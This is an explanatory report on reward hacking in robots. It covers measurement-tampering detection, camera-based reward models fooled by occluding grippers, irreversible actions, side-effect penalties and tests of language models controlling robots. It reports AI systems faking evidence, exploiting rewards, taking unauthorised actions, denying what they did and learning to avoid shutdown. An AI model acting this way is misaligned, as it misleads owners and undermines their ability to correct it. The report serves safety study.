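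Bill Hibbard proposed a different remedy, basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. A robot that remembered pushing dirt under the sofa would still believe the dirt was there, so it would earn nothing for an image that showed no dirt. This would work only if the scoring program interpreted the robot's beliefs correctly and those beliefs were accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the beliefs must be accurate, but argues that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler and more serious problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

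A reward could also depend on everything the robot has observed and done, so that earlier pictures of dirt moving towards the sofa would lower the reward. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, then some reward of this kind prevents input tampering. But the proof uses a reward that the robot gets only for following that exact policy, and a designer who already knew the policy would not need to train one.

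### When all the measurements agree

Using several sensors helps little if an agent can fool all of them at once. *Measurement tampering* means interfering with several measurements of an outcome so that they all indicate success when the outcome has not occurred. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studied how to detect it in text.

One of their four datasets consists of short Python programs. Each creates a vault containing a diamond, then runs actions by a robber and a protector. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber removes the diamond, but all three measurements still pass because a rock of the same hardness remains and other lines have rewritten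 the other two checks.

The researchers trained detectors on easy programs, where the measurements were always right, and on harder ones, where some were wrong. They never gave the detectors the true answers for the harder programs. One method used disagreements between measurements. If the shine check passes but the hardness check fails, something has probably interfered with a measurement. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise these cases, then used it to look for signs of interference in programs where all the measurements passed.

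This method did best on a dataset of stories about an AI system with a profit target. In some of the stories, the system fakes the evidence that an auditor will check. The method also beat simple baselines on the diamonds and on a dataset of edited texts. The simple baselines did better than the new methods on the fourth dataset, where the question was whether a program that passed its tests was correct.

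Roger and colleagues created the false measurements themselves and did not train a model to tamper. Jiang and colleagues later trained a detector, also based on a model's internal activity, on exploits that a model had attempted, but those exploits targeted programming tests rather than several measurements of one outcome. For robots, disagreements between sensors could provide training examples for a detector, even if agreement between them proves little.

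### Moving the camera

A camera may be positioned where it can't show the outcome, even if nothing has interfered with it. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested whether reward models respond to this. They collected 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed from up to three cameras, and labelled whether each view was sufficient to judge the task. The best of the 27 evaluators ranked complete attempts well enough to choose between them, but none of the 27 gave any indication when the decisive view was missing.

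A reward model that can't signal missing evidence must still score a robot that hides its failure, and may well give it a high score. The survey lists one model, ProgressLM, that can answer "unanswerable", so designers could at least withhold the reward then.

Scores can also change when only the camera moves. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) compared scores for the same simulated attempts filmed from two positions. The reward from an existing model, ReWiND, changed by 18.5 percent, and the reward from the paper's own model, DiTaR, by 3.2 percent. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5's average error in scoring real robot videos ranged from about 0.3 to 1.4 points on a five-point scale across collections that differed in robot, scene and viewpoint.

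*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a second camera helps. It adapted Robometer, the reward model from the drawer experiments, to four simulated tasks and compared the model's progress scores with true progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average error. The two-camera columns combine a camera at an unfamiliar angle with one in a fixed position.

| Task | One camera, familiar angle | One camera, unfamiliar angle | Two cameras, scores averaged | Two cameras, scored together |
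|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a cube | 0.107 | 0.099 | 0.101 | 0.034 |
| Pushing a cube | 0.074 | 0.163 | 0.111 | 0.043 |
| Stacking cubes | 0.140 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Inserting a peg | 0.059 | 0.112 | 0.076 | 0.031 |

Changing the camera angle roughly doubled the error on two tasks and made little difference on the other two. Averaging the scores from two cameras helped on the same two tasks, but scoring the pictures together helped much more on all four. When one picture doesn't show whether a cube is on top of another or behind it, a model that scores both pictures together can use the clearer one, whereas an average still includes the score from the unclear one. The model that scored the pictures together also received the camera positions, which may explain some of the improvement.

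On real tasks with one fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, scoring the pictures together reduced the error by about 21 percent compared with averaging, well below the 41 to 69 percent reduction in simulation. Tu and colleagues also caution that two views can agree when neither shows the evidence needed. They measured errors on recorded attempts, without a policy learning to exploit the scores, so a low average error doesn't show that the scores would stay accurate during training.

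A student course project trained a simulated arm to move its gripper to a target, using a vision-language model to score its progress from a single camera's images. Before training, the students found that the scores followed the true distance fairly well when the gripper and target were side by side in the image (a correlation of 0.6), but not when one was in front of the other (−0.2).

After training, the gripper usually stopped on the line from the camera through the target, where it appeared to overlap the target. It reached the target in only 7 percent of attempts. The students then scored half the simulations from the front and half from the side, and success rose to 41 percent. Lining up the gripper for one camera no longer worked, because the gap would be visible from the other. This was one simulated task with few training runs, but the exploit resembles the hovering hand that fooled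 OpenAI's human judges.

### Which kind of reward is easier to game?

Sensors give a policy more ways to score well without breaking any rule. A developer can stop a coding agent from opening the test files, and Thaman removed most of the exploits in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* with restrictions like this. But a robot needs to move its arm and push objects to do its job, and those same movements can block a camera or hide a mistake.

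Rewards from cameras also usually need a learned model to interpret the images, which adds another source of error. Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments come closest to a direct comparison. The camera-based reward did worse in those experiments because of the learned model, so a better camera would not have helped.

Rewards computed in software are easier to corrupt completely if the agent can reach the code that computes them. An agent that replaces a checking function can pass every later test without doing any work, while a cleaning robot that hides dirt has to hide each piece. Robots in training usually can't reach their scoring code, but a robot with a general-purpose coding agent as its planner could, unless the developer keeps that code on a separate machine.

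A robot's designers can also combine sensors that fail for different reasons. In Bedi's peg task, the camera missed 6 percent of false successes and joint data missed 35 percent. If the misses were independent, both would miss only about 2 percent. This helps with ordinary mistakes, but training a policy against both sensors could make the false successes that both miss more common.

A camera-based reward is probably easier to game than a well-protected software check, but harder to game than a check whose code the agent can edit. There is still little evidence from hardware. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm for 6,000 steps on each of two tasks, using rewards from people or from models that processed video of the arm.

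| Source of reward | Success at moving a toy monkey (%) | Success at opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 10 |
| Human judgement | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

A reward read from a camera can teach a physical robot a real skill, and the choice of reward model matters a lot. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, and the shortfall compared with human judgement could come from ordinary scoring errors as well as exploits.

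The tests of missing views and of two-camera scoring also used real robots, but they measured only how well models judged recordings. The hovering hand and the student project's gripper were simulated. None of these experiments trained a physical robot to see whether it would learn to hide its failures from a camera, or whether a second camera would stop it.

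## What changes when actions are physical and cannot be undone?

An action is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state with an acceptable amount of money and effort. Irreversibility is therefore a matter of degree. A café can replace a broken mug for a few dollars, but no amount of money will replace one that somebody's late grandmother made. Mistakes can also become harder to undo over time. If a robot puts the wrong bracket in a tray of car parts, a worker can swap it in seconds, but once someone has bolted it into a car, correcting the mistake may mean dismantling part of the car.

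Developers usually notice reward hacking after it happens, then undo its effects, repair the reward and train again. If they can't undo the effects, repairing the reward only prevents future cases.

### Resets and rollback

In a simulator, the state of the world is a list of numbers. A program can save the list before an attempt and reload it afterwards, so a simulated arm can break the same glass repeatedly. Luo and colleagues relied on this for their repaired reward, which moved the drawers back and scored the attempt again.

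Ordinary software offers something similar, called *rollback*. Version control keeps earlier copies of code, a database can cancel changes it has not yet made final, and a coding agent can work inside a disposable copy of a computer. If the agent deletes a failing test, the developer can quickly restore it.

Rollback works only if someone copied the system before the action, someone notices the problem while the copy still exists, and the effects stayed inside that system. Software agents can break any of these conditions. For example, the agent in Gray Swan's test that deleted another team's file may have destroyed the only copy. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it had identified so far had minimal real-world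 impact, but once a form has arrived, only the recipient can decide to disregard it, and much the same is true of payments and emails.

A developer can undo most of what a coding agent does by restoring files, but after a robot attempts a task in a real room, somebody has to put everything back by hand.

### Keeping a way back

*Reset-aware learning* trains the robot to do some of this work itself by learning two policies, one that does the task and one that returns the scene to its starting arrangement. As the resetting policy practises, it learns to estimate how likely it is to succeed from each position. Before the task policy acts, the program checks this estimate for the proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the resetting policy takes over. A robot learning to push a cup across a table would stop pushing near the edge, because it has rarely got a cup back from the floor.

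The robot may have to drop a few cups before it learns this. The resetting policy also needs its own reward, which it can game like any other. If a camera is used to score whether the table looks the way it did at the start, turning a cracked cup so the crack faces away would count as a successful reset. The method is also little use for tasks that are meant to be irreversible, such as cracking an egg.

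Another approach is to subtract points for *side effects*, meaning changes to the surroundings that the task did not require. The difficulty is to define a side effect without listing every object in the house. One method, *attainable utility preservation*, picks a set of test goals unrelated to the task and penalises the robot for changing how well it could achieve them. In a simplified form, applied once at the end of a task, the reward is

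$$R' = R - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| V_i(x) - V_i(b) \right|$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $x$ is the state the robot has produced, and $b$ is a baseline state for comparison. $V_i$ measures how well the robot could achieve test goal $i$ from a given state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there are four test goals: displaying a vase, reaching the window, opening the door and charging the battery. A robot can save time worth 0.1 points by taking a shortcut that breaks the vase. This lowers the value for displaying the vase from 1 to 0 and leaves the other three unchanged, so the average change is 0.25. The penalty is $\lambda$ times this average, so it outweighs the time saved once $\lambda$ is above 0.4. Moving a chair adds almost no penalty, because the robot can move it back.

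This kind of penalty has several known failures, most caused by the choice of baseline. If $b$ is the state at the start of the task, the robot also loses points for changes that people make. If making toast is one of the test goals, the robot could score higher by stopping its owner from eating the last bread.

If $b$ is instead what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, the robot can have a reason to undo its good work. Suppose it earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so an intact vase counts as a change from $b$. After collecting its reward, the robot can avoid the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

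Designers can remove that incentive by comparing each action with doing nothing for a single moment, but this can miss delayed harm. Putting a pan of oil on a hot stove changes little at first, and by the time the oil catches fire, doing nothing is no better than anything else the robot might do.

The penalty also protects only what the test goals depend on. For example, a robot can still reach the window after scratching the floor, so a penalty based on that goal would not discourage scratching. If $\lambda$ is too small, the penalty has no effect, and if it is too large, the robot gets the most reward by standing still. On a physical robot, the values $V_i$ would be estimated from sensor readings, so the penalty is another proxy that training could exploit.

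### Irreversible moves in a small grid

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested how language models behave when nobody has told them what to leave intact, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. They converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017, into text. Some of the puzzles have a hidden score for safe behaviour as well as the visible reward. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B each played 100 episodes of every puzzle, each of at most 50 moves.

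One puzzle, based on the game Sokoban, has a box between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. The original puzzle subtracts 10 points from the hidden score for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. In a text version, all four models earned more visible reward than hidden score, by an average of 6.4 to 9.5 points. If this version uses the same penalties, the models left the box in a corner or against a wall in at least 64 percent of episodes.

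Çağatan and Zhao do not treat this gap as large. It is also weak evidence of specification gaming, because the prompts gave the models only the grid, their position and the available moves, and a person with the same information might well push the box into the corner too. The result is still useful because these models often made the irreversible move by default, and people who give a household robot a task will also leave most of their wishes unstated.

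The second half of the study is better evidence about reward hacking because it involved training. Çağatan and Zhao applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the visible reward, which the game program computed. In a puzzle modelled on the boat race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step back and forth over one arrow. This earned them about 22 points of visible reward but a hidden score near zero. Completing laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50. The untrained models showed no such gap between visible reward and hidden score, so training on the visible reward produced it.

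In another puzzle, the agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water, which ends the episode. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. Çağatan and Zhao think that the models mistook the water for the goal, and that training reinforced the mistake because each move subtracted a point and drowning early meant fewer moves. In one of the 14-billion-parameter runs, the model learned to reach the goal.

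In a grid, the agent starts the next episode dry. A developer training a physical robot with this reward would have to replace the robot each time it got wet, and would presumably notice the problem after losing the first one. The exploit is therefore far less likely to survive training on hardware, but a policy that learned it in simulation could still cause damage on its first real attempt.

### How often and how much

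A robot could exploit its reward less often than a coding agent and still do more harm. With $N$ tasks, an exploit rate of $p$, a share $u$ of exploits that nobody catches, and an average cost of $c$ for each uncaught exploit, the expected loss is

$$L = N \times p \times u \times c$$

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Software agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
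| Exploit rate | 1% | 0.2% |
| Exploits | 100 | 20 |
| Share uncaught | 5% | 50% |
| Uncaught exploits | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of each | \$1,000 | \$5,000 |
| Expected loss | \$5,000 | \$50,000 |

The robot exploits its reward a fifth as often, but its owner loses ten times as much. An uncaught exploit costs five times as much on the robot, which exactly cancels the lower exploit rate, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from detection. If the owner caught 95 percent of the robot's exploits, the loss would fall to \$5,000.

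That calculation assumes that an exploit costs nothing once somebody catches it. This is nearly true for a coding agent whose developer can restore the files, but a robot may have broken something before anyone notices. If each caught exploit still causes \$2,000 in damage, the expected loss from the robot rises to \$70,000, and even perfect detection would leave a loss of \$40,000. To reduce the loss below that, the owner has to stop the action before it finishes.

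None of the last three inputs is well known. Exploit rates from tests are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use, and measuring a low rate on hardware is slow. If the true rate is 0.2 percent per trial, testers need about 1,500 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one exploit.

The share of exploits that go uncaught is even harder to measure, because nobody can count what they missed. An owner could estimate it by randomly sampling runs that looked fine and checking them another way, such as by opening the dishwasher and inspecting the plates.

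The average cost of an uncaught exploit may depend mostly on rare accidents. If one uncaught exploit in a thousand caused an injury that cost \$5 million, injuries alone would add \$5,000 to the average. A company that had recorded 500 of these exploits would have about a 60 percent chance of having seen no injury, so it might badly underestimate the average cost.

### What lowers the risk

Reinforcement learning finds exploits by trial and error, and a physical robot can make far fewer attempts than a simulated one. This should make elaborate exploits rare in training on hardware. Having fewer attempts protects less against exploits close to what the robot already does, such as picking up the wrong object, which RoboReward reinforced within an hour of practice. Habits learned in simulation can also carry over to hardware, as the wrong-drawer habit did.

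Many robots learn mainly by imitation, with no reward to hack. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says engineers usually train a model on recordings of a person guiding the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times. The company Physical Intelligence taught robots to insert a key and spread peanut butter this way, using cameras and no force sensors.

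Imitation can still go wrong. Luo and colleagues' robot arm sometimes opened the wrong drawer even when trained only on demonstrations. Developers also reintroduce the proxy if they use a reward model to choose or weight the demonstrations, or if they later refine the policy with reinforcement learning.

Robots can also have physical safeguards that work whatever the policy does. Engineers can set limits on each joint's speed and force in the motor controller, which the policy cannot change. The kinetic energy of a moving arm is $\frac{1}{2}mv^2$, so slowing an arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms from 1 metre per second to 0.25 reduces its energy from 2.5 joules to about 0.16. An emergency stop lets a person halt the machine.

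Force limits and emergency stops do more to reduce injuries than to prevent reward hacking. A force limit doesn't stop a robot from opening the wrong drawer, because that takes no more force than opening the right one, and a force that is safe for a wooden drawer can crush a strawberry. An emergency stop helps only if somebody sees the problem in time, and a humanoid robot that loses power while standing may fall on whatever is next to it.

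Training can also teach a policy to avoid being stopped if interrupted runs earn less reward. One of the gridworld puzzles tests for this with a tile that may shut the agent down on its way to the goal. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got the best hidden score of the four models, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect and walked into it on purpose. A good score on such a test may therefore be accidental, and it's safer to build the stop mechanism so that the policy cannot affect it.

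Safeguards inside the model can also block helpful actions. Xie, Rice and Correll (2025), in *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force*, studied models that turn images and instructions into forceful robot movements. In tasks involving contact with human body parts, safeguards reduced both harmful and helpful behaviour. A robot that helps a patient sit up has to push on the patient, so a rule against pushing people would prevent it from helping.

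### What raises the risk

People rarely think to mention force or fragility when they describe a task, so a reward based on the description may omit them too. In another student project, GPT-4o wrote rewards for a simulated arm. One reward, for picking up an object and moving it to a target, gave the arm 1 point if the object was within 5 centimetres of the target and otherwise subtracted the remaining distance. The arm would earn the full point even if it slammed the object down at the target.

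The students then showed GPT-4o the training results, had it revise its rewards, and tried several changes to the training. Adding a KL penalty raised success at this task from 52 to 93 percent, but the share of movements with an abrupt change of command also rose, from 24.4 to 57.5 percent. The simulator did not model force realistically, so abruptness is only a rough guide to damage. Still, the most successful policy was also the most abrupt, and a developer who looked only at the success rate would have chosen it.

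Penalising rough movement directly had mixed results. In a second task, sliding an object to a target, penalties cut abrupt changes from 14.3 to 4.8 percent and barely affected success. Penalties of the same strength nearly eliminated abrupt changes in the first task, but success fell to 3 percent. A developer would probably have to tune the penalty separately for each task.

Language models add other risks when they control the robot. A model may bring habits from its earlier training, and models that learned to cheat on coding tasks have misbehaved on unrelated ones. Language models are also slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) estimated that balancing a legged robot by direct control would require about 83 commands per second, while the models tested could issue one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second would travel between 0.6 and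 1.25 metres between commands. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website, also names delay and reliability as limits in safety-critical work, though its author suspects both can be overcome.

In practice, a language model usually gives instructions to a faster policy that handles the movements. Berman and colleagues found that models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly. The best model completed 5.5 percent of tasks when moving an arm step by step in a simulated kitchen, but models did much better when they supervised a policy trained for the arm. The researchers also had models design the reward and train a walking policy. A developer who has a model do this needs to check the reward for the same omissions as in GPT-4o's.

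### Tests of language models in control of robots

In September 2026, the group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a benchmark that used real two-armed robots. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and a robot model called MolmoAct2 each received five deliberately hazardous instructions. The 300 trials produced 22 explicit refusals, 20 of them from one model on one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused the task every time, and the other 280 trials produced only 2 refusals.

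*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) describes tasks that included stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. The other report counts 22 refusals in 300 trials, which implies that the arms attempted about 93 percent of the tasks. The two reports probably count attempts differently.

RoboHarm tests whether robots obey harmful orders. This isn't reward hacking, because the robots were doing what the instructions asked, but it shows that a developer can't count on a model to refuse a dangerous action just because the action is physical. Popular AI sensibly concludes that the machine needs its own limits.

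In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios, both as written hypotheticals and with the model controlling a simulated robot. In the written hypotheticals, the models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless. But when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

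The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these are not real-world rates. They also found that the models often failed to understand their surroundings, which would make many of the failures mistakes rather than exploits. The denials are more relevant to reward hacking, because an owner who relies on the robot's account of its work would be misled in the cases that matter most. The denials also suggest that a model's good behaviour in text is poor evidence of how the same model will behave in a robot.

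Some earlier models failed even when they only had to judge an action described in text. Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes a study in which several models rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to intimidate office workers with a kitchen knife.

### How far deployment has gone

Robots controlled by general-purpose models improved quickly in late 2026. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot-control benchmarks, ahead of every system designed for robots. On the five benchmarks it has tracked longest, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are still slow.

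Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) shows how uneven these abilities are. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, with five practice episodes and then ten scored episodes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes. It was perfect at playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

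The success conditions also differ in how much they protect the surroundings. The coffee task allows at most 5 percent of the water to spill. The navigation task requires the robot to reach the goal without moving a package, and every model met that requirement. The dishwasher task requires only that the dish rest in the rack with the robot's hands away from it, so a robot could bang the dish against the counter on the way and still succeed.

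Factory work is further along. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, picked metal brackets from loose bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed. Another model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96 percent of the time.

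Jeff Cardenas, chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said that a few weeks of further training had markedly improved performance and that performance fell only slightly on the real line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). But this was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted. If the 96 percent came from 25 trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80 to nearly 100 percent; with 1,000 trials, the range would narrow to about 95 to 97 percent.

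Sorting brackets is also a low-risk first task, because the parts are sturdy and a worker can easily correct a mistake before the bracket goes into a car. Homes have more fragile objects, more people within reach and fewer trained staff to notice an error.

As robots spread, it may be hard to tell how many accidents reward hacking causes. The same injury could result from a policy that exploited its reward, a faulty sensor, or a robot that had not learned its task well. Investigators would need to know which reward the developer used in training and whether the harmful movement scored well on it. Developers hold most of that information, so outsiders will depend on what they disclose.
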